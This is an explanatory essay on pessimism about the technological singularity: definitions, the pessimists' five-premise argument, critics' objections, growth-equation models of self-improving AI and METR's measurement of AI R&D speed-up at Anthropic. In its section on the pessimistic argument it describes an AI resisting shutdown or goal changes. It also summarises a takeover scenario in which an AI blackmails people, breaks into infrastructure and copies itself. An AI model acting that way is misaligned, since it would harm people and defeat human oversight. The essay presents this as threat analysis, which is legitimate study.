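# Pessimism about the technological singularity: the arguments, the critics and why people believe it

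## What the singularity is and why some expect a catastrophe

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which artificial intelligence that improves itself makes technical progress too fast for humans to foresee or steer. Singularity pessimism is the view that this could really happen and would probably, or quite possibly, be a catastrophe for humanity. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and for decades it circulated mostly among science fiction writers, futurists and a few mathematicians. By 2026 the heads of large technology companies were announcing that the singularity had begun. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Elon Musk said so in January, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in July, and in August the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that they had been operating on that assumption since the first of January.

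They almost certainly meant different things. Stripe's evidence was a surge in new businesses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity was here. By that he meant AI speeding up science until humans struggle to keep pace (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). Most people who expect a catastrophe have in mind a machine that improves its own design until it far surpasses its makers.

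### Three ideas under one word

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, with three main groups among them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made much the same division in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

One idea is accelerating change. Technology helps people make more technology, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict roughly when a given invention will arrive.

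The event horizon is a different idea, named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. The argument is that humans have always been the cleverest things on the planet, and once something cleverer is making the decisions, humans can no longer predict what will happen. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess program Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. Taken strictly, the argument makes the future after superhuman AI completely unpredictable. A pessimist cannot accept it in that form, because it also rules out predictions of doom.

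The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", those would design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes this passage as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. The general process, in which AI helps build better AI that then does the same, is called recursive self-improvement. It becomes an explosion only if progress keeps speeding up and leaves human ability far behind.

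Yudkowsky's main point about the three views was that their modest versions support one another while their strong versions conflict. Suppose someone extends today's trend in computer chips to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the event horizon view, since no one is supposed to be able to see that far, and also the intelligence explosion view, since progress should leave the old trend line once machines are doing the design work. So a steady exponential on a chart of AI performance is good evidence of accelerating change but weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion, which should at some point bend the curve upwards.

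Chalmers, a philosopher, treats the intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity" and sets two others aside. The loose sense covers any rapid technological change with unpredictable results. The strict sense, borrowed from mathematics, requires speed and intelligence to become infinite in a finite time, which known physics does not allow. Few people hold the strict view, and Sandberg complains that critics who dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible have usually mistaken the strict view for the common one.

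The explosion is supposed to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers's rough measure is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), written for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, gives a definition that combines these ideas. Eden holds that every careful account of a singularity in this century has the same three essential parts. The first is acceleration in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output. The second is discontinuity, a turning point after which human affairs cannot go on as before, whether the turn takes hours or decades. The third is superintelligence.

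Stripe's singularity fails this test because a 50% rise in sign-ups in a year is only acceleration. The physicist Eric Chaisson's view also fails it. He accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to call its arrival a sharper break than earlier steps in cosmic evolution. Clark's claim comes closer. He cites AI systems solving long-standing mathematical problems and contributing to their own development, and he expects science as a whole to speed up. But he describes the early stages of a process and does not say that a superintelligence exists. In Eden's terms, Clark says that the acceleration has started and expects the rest to follow.

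Eden also rejects the robot uprising of films such as *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on humans out of hatred. He argues that serious accounts of the danger concern AI that is indifferent to people. He separates two scenarios that newspapers often confuse. In the first, which is the one the pessimists argue about, the superintelligence is a machine. In the second, it is us or our descendants, enhanced by technology and merged with computers. The word "singularity" has therefore been used for both a grave threat to human existence and the end of disease and ageing, which explains some of the heated disagreement.

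### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

Good did not start out as a pessimist. His 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He had helped to break German codes during the Second World War, working with Alan Turing and some of the earliest electronic computers, and he wrote the paper during the Cold War, with the nuclear arms race in mind. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, suggests that this history is connected to Good's claim, since machines had helped to save the world once and might do it again. Good also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would rely on vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes the systems of 2026, though he expected the machine before 2000.

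In his best-known line, Good calls such a machine the last invention that people need ever make. Barrat points out that people who quote the line tend to leave out the condition that follows, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1998, aged 82, Good wrote in a short autobiographical note for an award that he now suspected the word "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought that, because of international competition, no one would be able to stop the machines from taking over.

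Good never used the word "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had used it earlier, in a conversation that a colleague reported in 1958, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the word to superhuman intelligence, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Any of these would lead to a point at which, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

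Vinge is hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist. He called himself a technological optimist and could imagine a world full of "benevolent gods", but he also thought that Good had avoided the worst implications of his own idea. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility", he wrote, and perhaps not the most frightening one, given how humans treat animals. He believed that competition made the singularity unavoidable, so people could only try to make its starting conditions more favorable.

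The leading optimist is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote the 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. As Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*, he argues that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but another takes over before progress stalls, so overall growth is exponential. Kurzweil dates the singularity to the mid-2040s and describes it as a fusion of human and machine intelligence, which he sees as humanity's happy destiny. This is largely the human-enhancement scenario in Eden's scheme, so Kurzweil and the pessimists are often talking about different events.

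Others accepted Good's mechanism but did not share his optimism. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then brought the worry to a much wider audience with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how a superintelligent agent might emerge, how it would behave and how it could threaten humanity. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book, found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier work. Fisher and Severini credit it with a huge influence on elite opinion. They also note that Vinge thought the transformation inevitable, while Bostrom thought it likely, provided that technical trends continue and that superintelligence proves feasible.

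Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, no longer use the word "singularity" much, according to the introductory guide AISafety.info. This is partly because of its religious overtones. The fear of catastrophe has persisted, and its bluntest statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that bring them into conflict with humans, and that humans would lose. Sixty years earlier, Good thought human survival depended on the mechanism he described, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it depends on preventing that mechanism.

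### Whether it will happen and whether it would be good

Good's change of mind shows why whether AI will transform the world and whether that would be good need separate answers. He answered yes to the first question in both 1965 and 1998, but he changed his answer to the second.

Fisher and Severini complain that the question of whether AI's effects would be good or bad tends to crowd out the logically prior question of whether AI would have such large effects at all. In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, presented it as the assessment of the scientists and experts. Experts in fact disagreed about both questions, though their disagreement about the size of the effects was less visible.

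Sceptics, such as Palm Pilot inventor Jeff Hawkins, doubt that the singularity will happen. Hawkins has argued that a self-improving computer would run into limits on computer size and speed, so it would reach the same point that machines were heading for anyway, only sooner. Sceptics don't necessarily think poorly of AI, since Barrat mentions that Hawkins's company set out to build a general AI. Altman, an optimist, expects the singularity and told an interviewer that it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Yudkowsky, a pessimist, also expects it but thinks that everyone will die.

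Optimists and pessimists therefore agree with each other more than either group agrees with the sceptics. An argument that self-improvement must fizzle out counts against both. Nearly all the announcements of 2026 are news of rapid AI progress, which counts against the sceptics but doesn't help anyone choose between Altman's optimism and Yudkowsky's pessimism.

Many people fall between the two. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and an end to the human race among its dangers. Clark expects great wealth and "potentially great peril". Singularity pessimism is therefore a broad label, covering anyone who regards catastrophe as a serious possibility. At the far end, MIRI's *The Problem* reports that the institute's leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

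### The pessimistic argument

Pessimists have put their case in many forms. Most of them come down to five premises:

1. AI comes to do AI research as well as people do.
2. The resulting feedback carries it far beyond human ability.
3. Such a system could take power from humans.
4. Its goals would by default endanger them.
5. Humans would not correct it in time.

The catastrophe that pessimists expect could be either human extinction or a permanent loss of control, in which people survive but can never again decide their own future. Their fate would depend on what the machines wanted, much as the fate of most large animals now depends on what humans want. Yudkowsky and Soares stress extinction. But a definition limited to extinction would leave out loss of control, which Vinge found more frightening, and would count it as a success if humans were kept like well-treated pets.

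The first two premises are a version of an argument that Chalmers sets out more formally, which goes from human-level AI to AI above that level to superintelligence. His argument is meant to establish only that superintelligence is coming. The last three premises concern why the outcome would be bad. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* covers them in a similar way (superhuman systems will have goals, the goals will be bad enough to cause extinction, the systems will probably achieve them) and adds that whether the argument succeeds is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". For example, if each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe by this route is about 33%. To reach 90%, the premises need to average about 98% each. Someone can therefore find every premise plausible without being sure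 of the conclusion, or doubt the conclusion a good deal and still think it far too likely to ignore.

The first premise requires only that AI match people at the work of making better AI, not at everything. Pessimists add that the leading companies are pursuing this deliberately, since they say openly that they want AI able to do anything a human can.

MIRI's central claim about the step from there to superintelligence is that progress has no special reason to stop at the human level. The AI system AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human in three days, without studying human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Evolution could not easily give humans bigger brains because a wider birth canal would eventually interfere with walking, but engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing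 power by connecting ten times as many chips. Because an AI is software, it can also help redesign itself.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could take power from humans. The AI could begin by paying, persuading or blackmailing people to act for it, then break into the systems that run infrastructure, and eventually control robots and machinery of its own. It could copy itself at once, whereas a human takes some twenty years to reach adulthood, and all the copies could work day and night towards one goal. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know the details. They compare the contest to a game against Stockfish, a strong chess program that anyone can expect to win without being able to predict its moves. Pessimists use the same reasoning to forecast an outcome beyond the event horizon without predicting the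 steps that lead to it.

The premise about goals rests on misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Engineers start with billions of random numbers and let an automatic process adjust them until the outputs improve, rather than writing a modern AI's goals into it directly. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to growing a plant. Training rewards behaviour, but the goals that come to drive that behaviour may be different from the ones the engineers wanted. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food and so produced humans who like sweetness, and who later invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. A superintelligence might likewise pursue something other than what its training was meant to instil. It could harm people without disliking them, just as people clear orangutans' forests for the land even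 though most people wish orangutans well.

A fault of this kind would matter less if engineers could find and fix it, as they do with other software. MIRI gives two reasons to doubt that they could. First, an AI pursuing a goal will treat a shutdown or a change to that goal as an obstacle, because either would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Second, some faults may show up only once a system is powerful enough to be dangerous, and the first serious failure could then leave nobody able to try again. Vinge gave another reason in 1993, arguing that any country or company that holds back only ensures that a competitor gets there first. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute only this last argument. AI Frontiers reports that they chose the "if" in their title deliberately, and that they cite the Cold War and the depletion of the ozone layer as dangers from which humanity has already managed to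 pull back.

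## Whether self-improving AI would improve without limit

A machine able to improve AI could make smaller gains each round and stall well short of superintelligence, although Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. So someone can accept that AI will come to do AI research as well as people do and still reject the pessimists' next premise, that improving itself would take AI far beyond human ability.

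### Chalmers's argument

In Chalmers's argument, a machine more intelligent than its makers must be able to build things they could not, including a machine more intelligent than itself. If every machine in the series can build a more intelligent one and does so, and the gains don't shrink, the series ends in superintelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations.

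Chalmers uses the term "proportionality thesis" for the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks this is perhaps the most promising place for an opponent to attack. A 10% gain might produce only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. A machine could then keep improving itself forever without becoming more than about 21% more intelligent than it was at the start.

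His direct evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. A sceptic can agree that returns were high then but deny that they would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

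Chalmers has a better defence. He argues that the thesis doesn't need to hold everywhere. It is enough if one kind of AI system can keep producing better systems of the same kind for a limited number of generations, say 100, so he can accept that returns run out eventually. He still needs a reason to think they would last that long, and he relies mainly on plausibility, not proof, arguing that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the upper limit of intelligence. He thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is a decision, by people or by the machines themselves, not to build the next generation.

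### What would be growing

These arguments all treat intelligence as a quantity that can be measured on a scale. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) points out that the answer can depend on the choice of scale, because growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one. Walsh, an AI researcher, expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would show runaway growth.

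Thorstad notes that the best computer chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over those fifty years. Thorstad asks what "intelligent" could mean in that claim, and why more of it should bring a proportionate gain in design ability. He also cites research in which exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

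The chess ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the standard Elo scale is logarithmic. Each fixed rise in points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in odds, and it is unclear which description is better. This somewhat weakens Thorstad's argument, but it also weakens the evidence from any chart that shows AI improving exponentially.

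Chalmers responds to the vagueness by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build systems that program better still. It also requires that some ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with it. This version doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing. It also avoids Thorstad's complaint about confusing intelligence with design ability, since design ability is now what explodes. But Chalmers has to show that the other abilities would follow, and he admits that this is an open question.

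More recent work suggests that this is a serious gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow abilities that help make AI algorithms more efficient from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. In the paper's model, the narrow abilities can accelerate while the broad ones don't, for example because there is too little data to learn the broad ones from. Ord similarly notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and he worries that even a system with unlimited computing power might do poorly on tasks where there is no clean way to score answers. He also warns that some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, a machine's average time between mistakes becomes infinite once it gets everything on the test right.

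Walsh's favourite objection is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. When he wrote, neural networks had become far better at recognising speech, but no speech recogniser had improved neural networks. People had done that, slowly and with difficulty. He adds that humans find it much easier to learn a new skill than to learn how to learn. The distinction is sound, but the example is out of date, because AI research is now one of the tasks that AI systems perform. Ord mentions systems that have found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. A system that does AI research well is improving AI, though how much this speeds up research is an empirical question.

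Two of Walsh's other objections are also much weaker once an AI can do research. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, he says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to come from faster chips alone. But under the pessimists' first premise the AI is already a competent researcher, and one that thinks a hundred times faster does a century of thinking in a year. Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a special tipping point. Chalmers can agree, because his argument depends on the ability to build better systems, which a machine well below human level overall could in principle have.

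### Limits and diminishing returns

Even the most intelligent machine would face limits, and an intelligence explosion could end at any of them. Walsh lists the speed of light and the existence of problems that no computer can solve. Ord adds several that might be reached much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, the best neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm, and the available training data may leave out whole areas of knowledge.

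The pessimists' argument depends on how far above humans the limit lies. Walsh sees no more reason to think that it is close to human level than that it is far above it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, offer a rough calculation. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in the thirty years from birth to productive adulthood. By early 2025 companies were using close to 10^26 operations to train their most powerful systems. If a brain can learn so much with a hundredth of the computation, AI training should have a lot of room to become more efficient. However, the figure for the brain is very uncertain, and the comparison is better evidence of how little computation a machine could need to match a person than of how far it could surpass one.

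Diminishing returns could end self-improvement long before it reached any ceiling. In Walsh's example, each generation improves by half as much as the last, and the system never exceeds double its original intelligence. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed more labour and capital to maintain that pace. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it won't go away when machines take over the research.

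He is right about that, but progress also depends on the number of researchers, and when AI does the research, better AI means more of them. For example, an eighteenfold increase in research effort, or a little over four doublings, produced about 21 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip. If the chips themselves had been doing the research, they would have supplied far more extra labour than the work required, though not the money for new factories. So even with diminishing returns, the answer depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder.

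### The growth equation

Many models of self-improving AI use a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A measures the AI's capability, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r sets how strongly current capability feeds back into the speed of improvement. If r is 0, there is no feedback and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If r is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. If r is above 1, A follows a hyperbola, a curve that becomes vertical at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

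Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. Small differences in r then have large consequences:

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 years | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 years | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | vertical asymptote |

After one year the three cases are hard to tell apart. Ord warns that measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy, so if the true value is near the borderline, it will be extremely hard to predict the outcome.

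To see where r comes from, Ord starts with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In this model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers yields only about 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) is greater than 0 and represents Thorstad's fishing problem: the larger it is, the faster new ideas become hard to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology advances, so Jones's model doesn't even produce exponential growth.

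Now let AI do the research, and let A stand for how efficiently the AI uses computing power. The amount of AI labour is the computing power, C, multiplied by that efficiency, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant that takes the place of k, and the equation reduces to the original one with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which means that the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer.

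Thorstad's evidence about drugs and chips shows that β is greater than 0. Defenders of an explosion already accept this, as he acknowledges, and build it into their models. He would need to show that β is larger than λ, or soon will be.

Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks how long fast growth could last. The model treats λ and β as fixed, but they may change. In 1960 a well-known model fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead. Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion is also hyperbolic. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Bostrom gives reasons to expect fast improvement, such as training an AI on a much larger library. Thorstad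 finds several of them plausible, but thinks they would support a burst of progress rather than a long run of it.

Ord replies that probably nobody working on these models believes capability would really become infinite, and that the hyperbola only has to fit a substantial stretch of the curve better than an exponential does. Because the curve is so steep, a short stretch of time can cover an enormous range of capability. This is a reasonable defence of the equation as a tool, but it gives no independent reason to think that AI will follow it.

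Ord also notes that this model describes an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence, since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more capable. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency and capability separately. In its model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and also reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks complement one another, so additional AI labour helps less and less if the human share does not shrink.

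### How long each round takes

The growth equation assumes that improvement is continuous. In practice an AI helps to design a successor, a company trains the successor, and only then can it start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone placed too near a loudspeaker. The howl rises in steps, each lasting as long as the sound takes to travel back to the microphone, although it seems to rise smoothly. For AI the steps could last months or years.

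If every round of improvement takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many rounds can have happened by any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if the gain in each round equals the square of A, the continuous equation predicts that A becomes infinite at a finite time. With rounds of fixed length, A instead grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but always finite.

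Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, and the gains from those rounds to add up to more than any finite amount. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If the rounds instead take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and a singularity occurs even if A rises by only one point each time. A true singularity therefore depends much more on how quickly the machines can repeat the process than on how much they gain each time.

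Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI takes over the research. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so computing speed becomes infinite at year 4.

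Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because someone still has to make the chips. The first five doublings finish at years 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4, so at the date of the supposed singularity computers are only 32 times faster than at the start. By year 5 there have been nine doublings, and computers are 512 times faster. From then on their speed grows sixteenfold every year. The three-month minimum prevents the singularity, but speed still doubles eight times as often as when AI took over.

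Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between generations of AI could get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main phase of AI training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes a system better, and the gains would probably run out quickly. He finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have several phases. Progress would be exponential at human speed at first, then accelerate as AI took over the research and the generations got shorter. Once they could get no shorter, progress would be exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally level off.

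AI could end up far beyond human ability even if its rate of progress never became infinite, so a limit on that rate is not very reassuring. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would deliver a decade of progress every year, and that society's ability to understand and respond to AI might not keep up.

### Whether scarce computing power would stop it

Thorstad's other main objection is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time were eliminated but the rest could not be reduced, the program would run only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that if AI rapidly improves some of the algorithms used in training but not others, AI progress may come in a temporary "growth spurt" that lasts until the neglected algorithms become the bottleneck.

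The most debated bottleneck is computing power, because chips and the factories that make them take years to build. Eth and Davidson therefore ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research but had only existing chips. Any intelligence explosion would then have to come from better software alone.

Eth and Davidson estimate how many times software improves twofold each time the total research effort put into it doubles. This is roughly λ divided by β in Jones's model, so again a value above 1 means progress accelerates. For image recognition the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software the estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain class of logic problems. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, they put the value for AI software between 1 and 4.

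Eth and Davidson acknowledge a problem with this evidence. All these improvements happened while computing power was growing rapidly, and researchers use computing power to run experiments. Some of the progress that seems to come from more researchers may therefore come from more chips. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range that now spans the threshold. They put the probability of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no human intervention to stop it.

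They have several reasons for not going lower. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A huge number of tireless AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them and stop each one once its result was clear.

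Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace computing power. If the two are good substitutes, many AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If they are strong complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, more of one is useless without more of the other. In their basic model, they found that the two are strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, they found almost perfect complements, which made an explosion from software alone look unlikely.

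The answer depends on whether progress requires experiments at the largest scale. The first model is the better guide if small experiments are informative enough, as Eth and Davidson hope, and the second is better if important ideas show their value only in the largest systems. The data don't yet settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only limited figures on computing power and wages, and a year later, working with Cunningham and colleagues, they described the earlier results as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the bottleneck out of its model.

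Fixed hardware is an artificial assumption. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. Their rough calculation suggests that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

Experiments and training take time, even with plenty of chips. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a more intelligent researcher picks better ideas to test but can't make a test finish sooner. In Luuk's model, intelligence is the probability of picking the best available idea rather than one at random. A researcher who scores 0.9 makes discoveries at most nine times as fast as one who scores 0.1, however difficult the problem. This is a good argument against sudden leaps in fields such as biology, where experiments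 are slow. It is weaker for AI research because tests can be much faster in purely digital fields, as Luuk accepts. The model also assumes that intelligence never shortens a test, whereas Eth and Davidson think AI researchers would find ways to do so.

Training a new system from scratch can take months, and Eth and Davidson think that this too could shrink. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 25% less, they fit into eight. This meets Ord's condition on generation times, but Ord expects the runs to reach some minimum length, and Eth and Davidson don't claim that they could shrink forever. Shortening the runs also uses up efficiency gains that could go towards a more powerful system. A company that makes training 30 times more efficient could finish in a third of the time, but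 would then have only a tenfold improvement left for making the system more powerful.

How much this matters also depends on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research, and how much better software can get before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden model both in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). A fast enough start could be dangerous even if progress slowed from the first day. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which AI software initially doubles in capability every three days, but the return on research is 0.9, just too low for an explosion. The first year would still bring about 30 doublings, or five years of progress at the pace of early 2025. The second year would bring about a year and a half of progress at that pace, and the third about a year.

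## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Whether self-improvement peters out or leads to an intelligence explosion depends on numbers that can't be worked out from theory, so researchers have tried to measure them. As late as the end of 2025, a sceptic could say that there was nothing to measure. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that every experiment designed to test self-improvement had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then plateaued. El Louadi also argued that people had come up with every major advance in AI design since 2023, and that there were "exactly zero instances" of the process Good had described in a paper sixty years earlier.

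The evidence for this was weaker than the conclusion. El Louadi cites two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering and gain little after two to four extra steps. But a model that thinks longer about a question isn't building a better model, so this hardly tests Good's idea. El Louadi also presents a graph in which AI's errors decline smoothly, with no sign of acceleration. The line was calculated by putting the growth in computing power into a formula that predicts error, so it could not show AI speeding up its own development even if that were happening. El Louadi also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, an exam-style test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose almost fivefold, but gains on a test marked out of 100 have to shrink as scores approach the top.

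El Louadi's claim that no AI had kept improving itself without people was better supported. It was still true a year later, but by then AI was doing much of the work alongside people.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

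METR's access was unusually good but limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for models Anthropic had not released, but did not request or receive access to try those models itself. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

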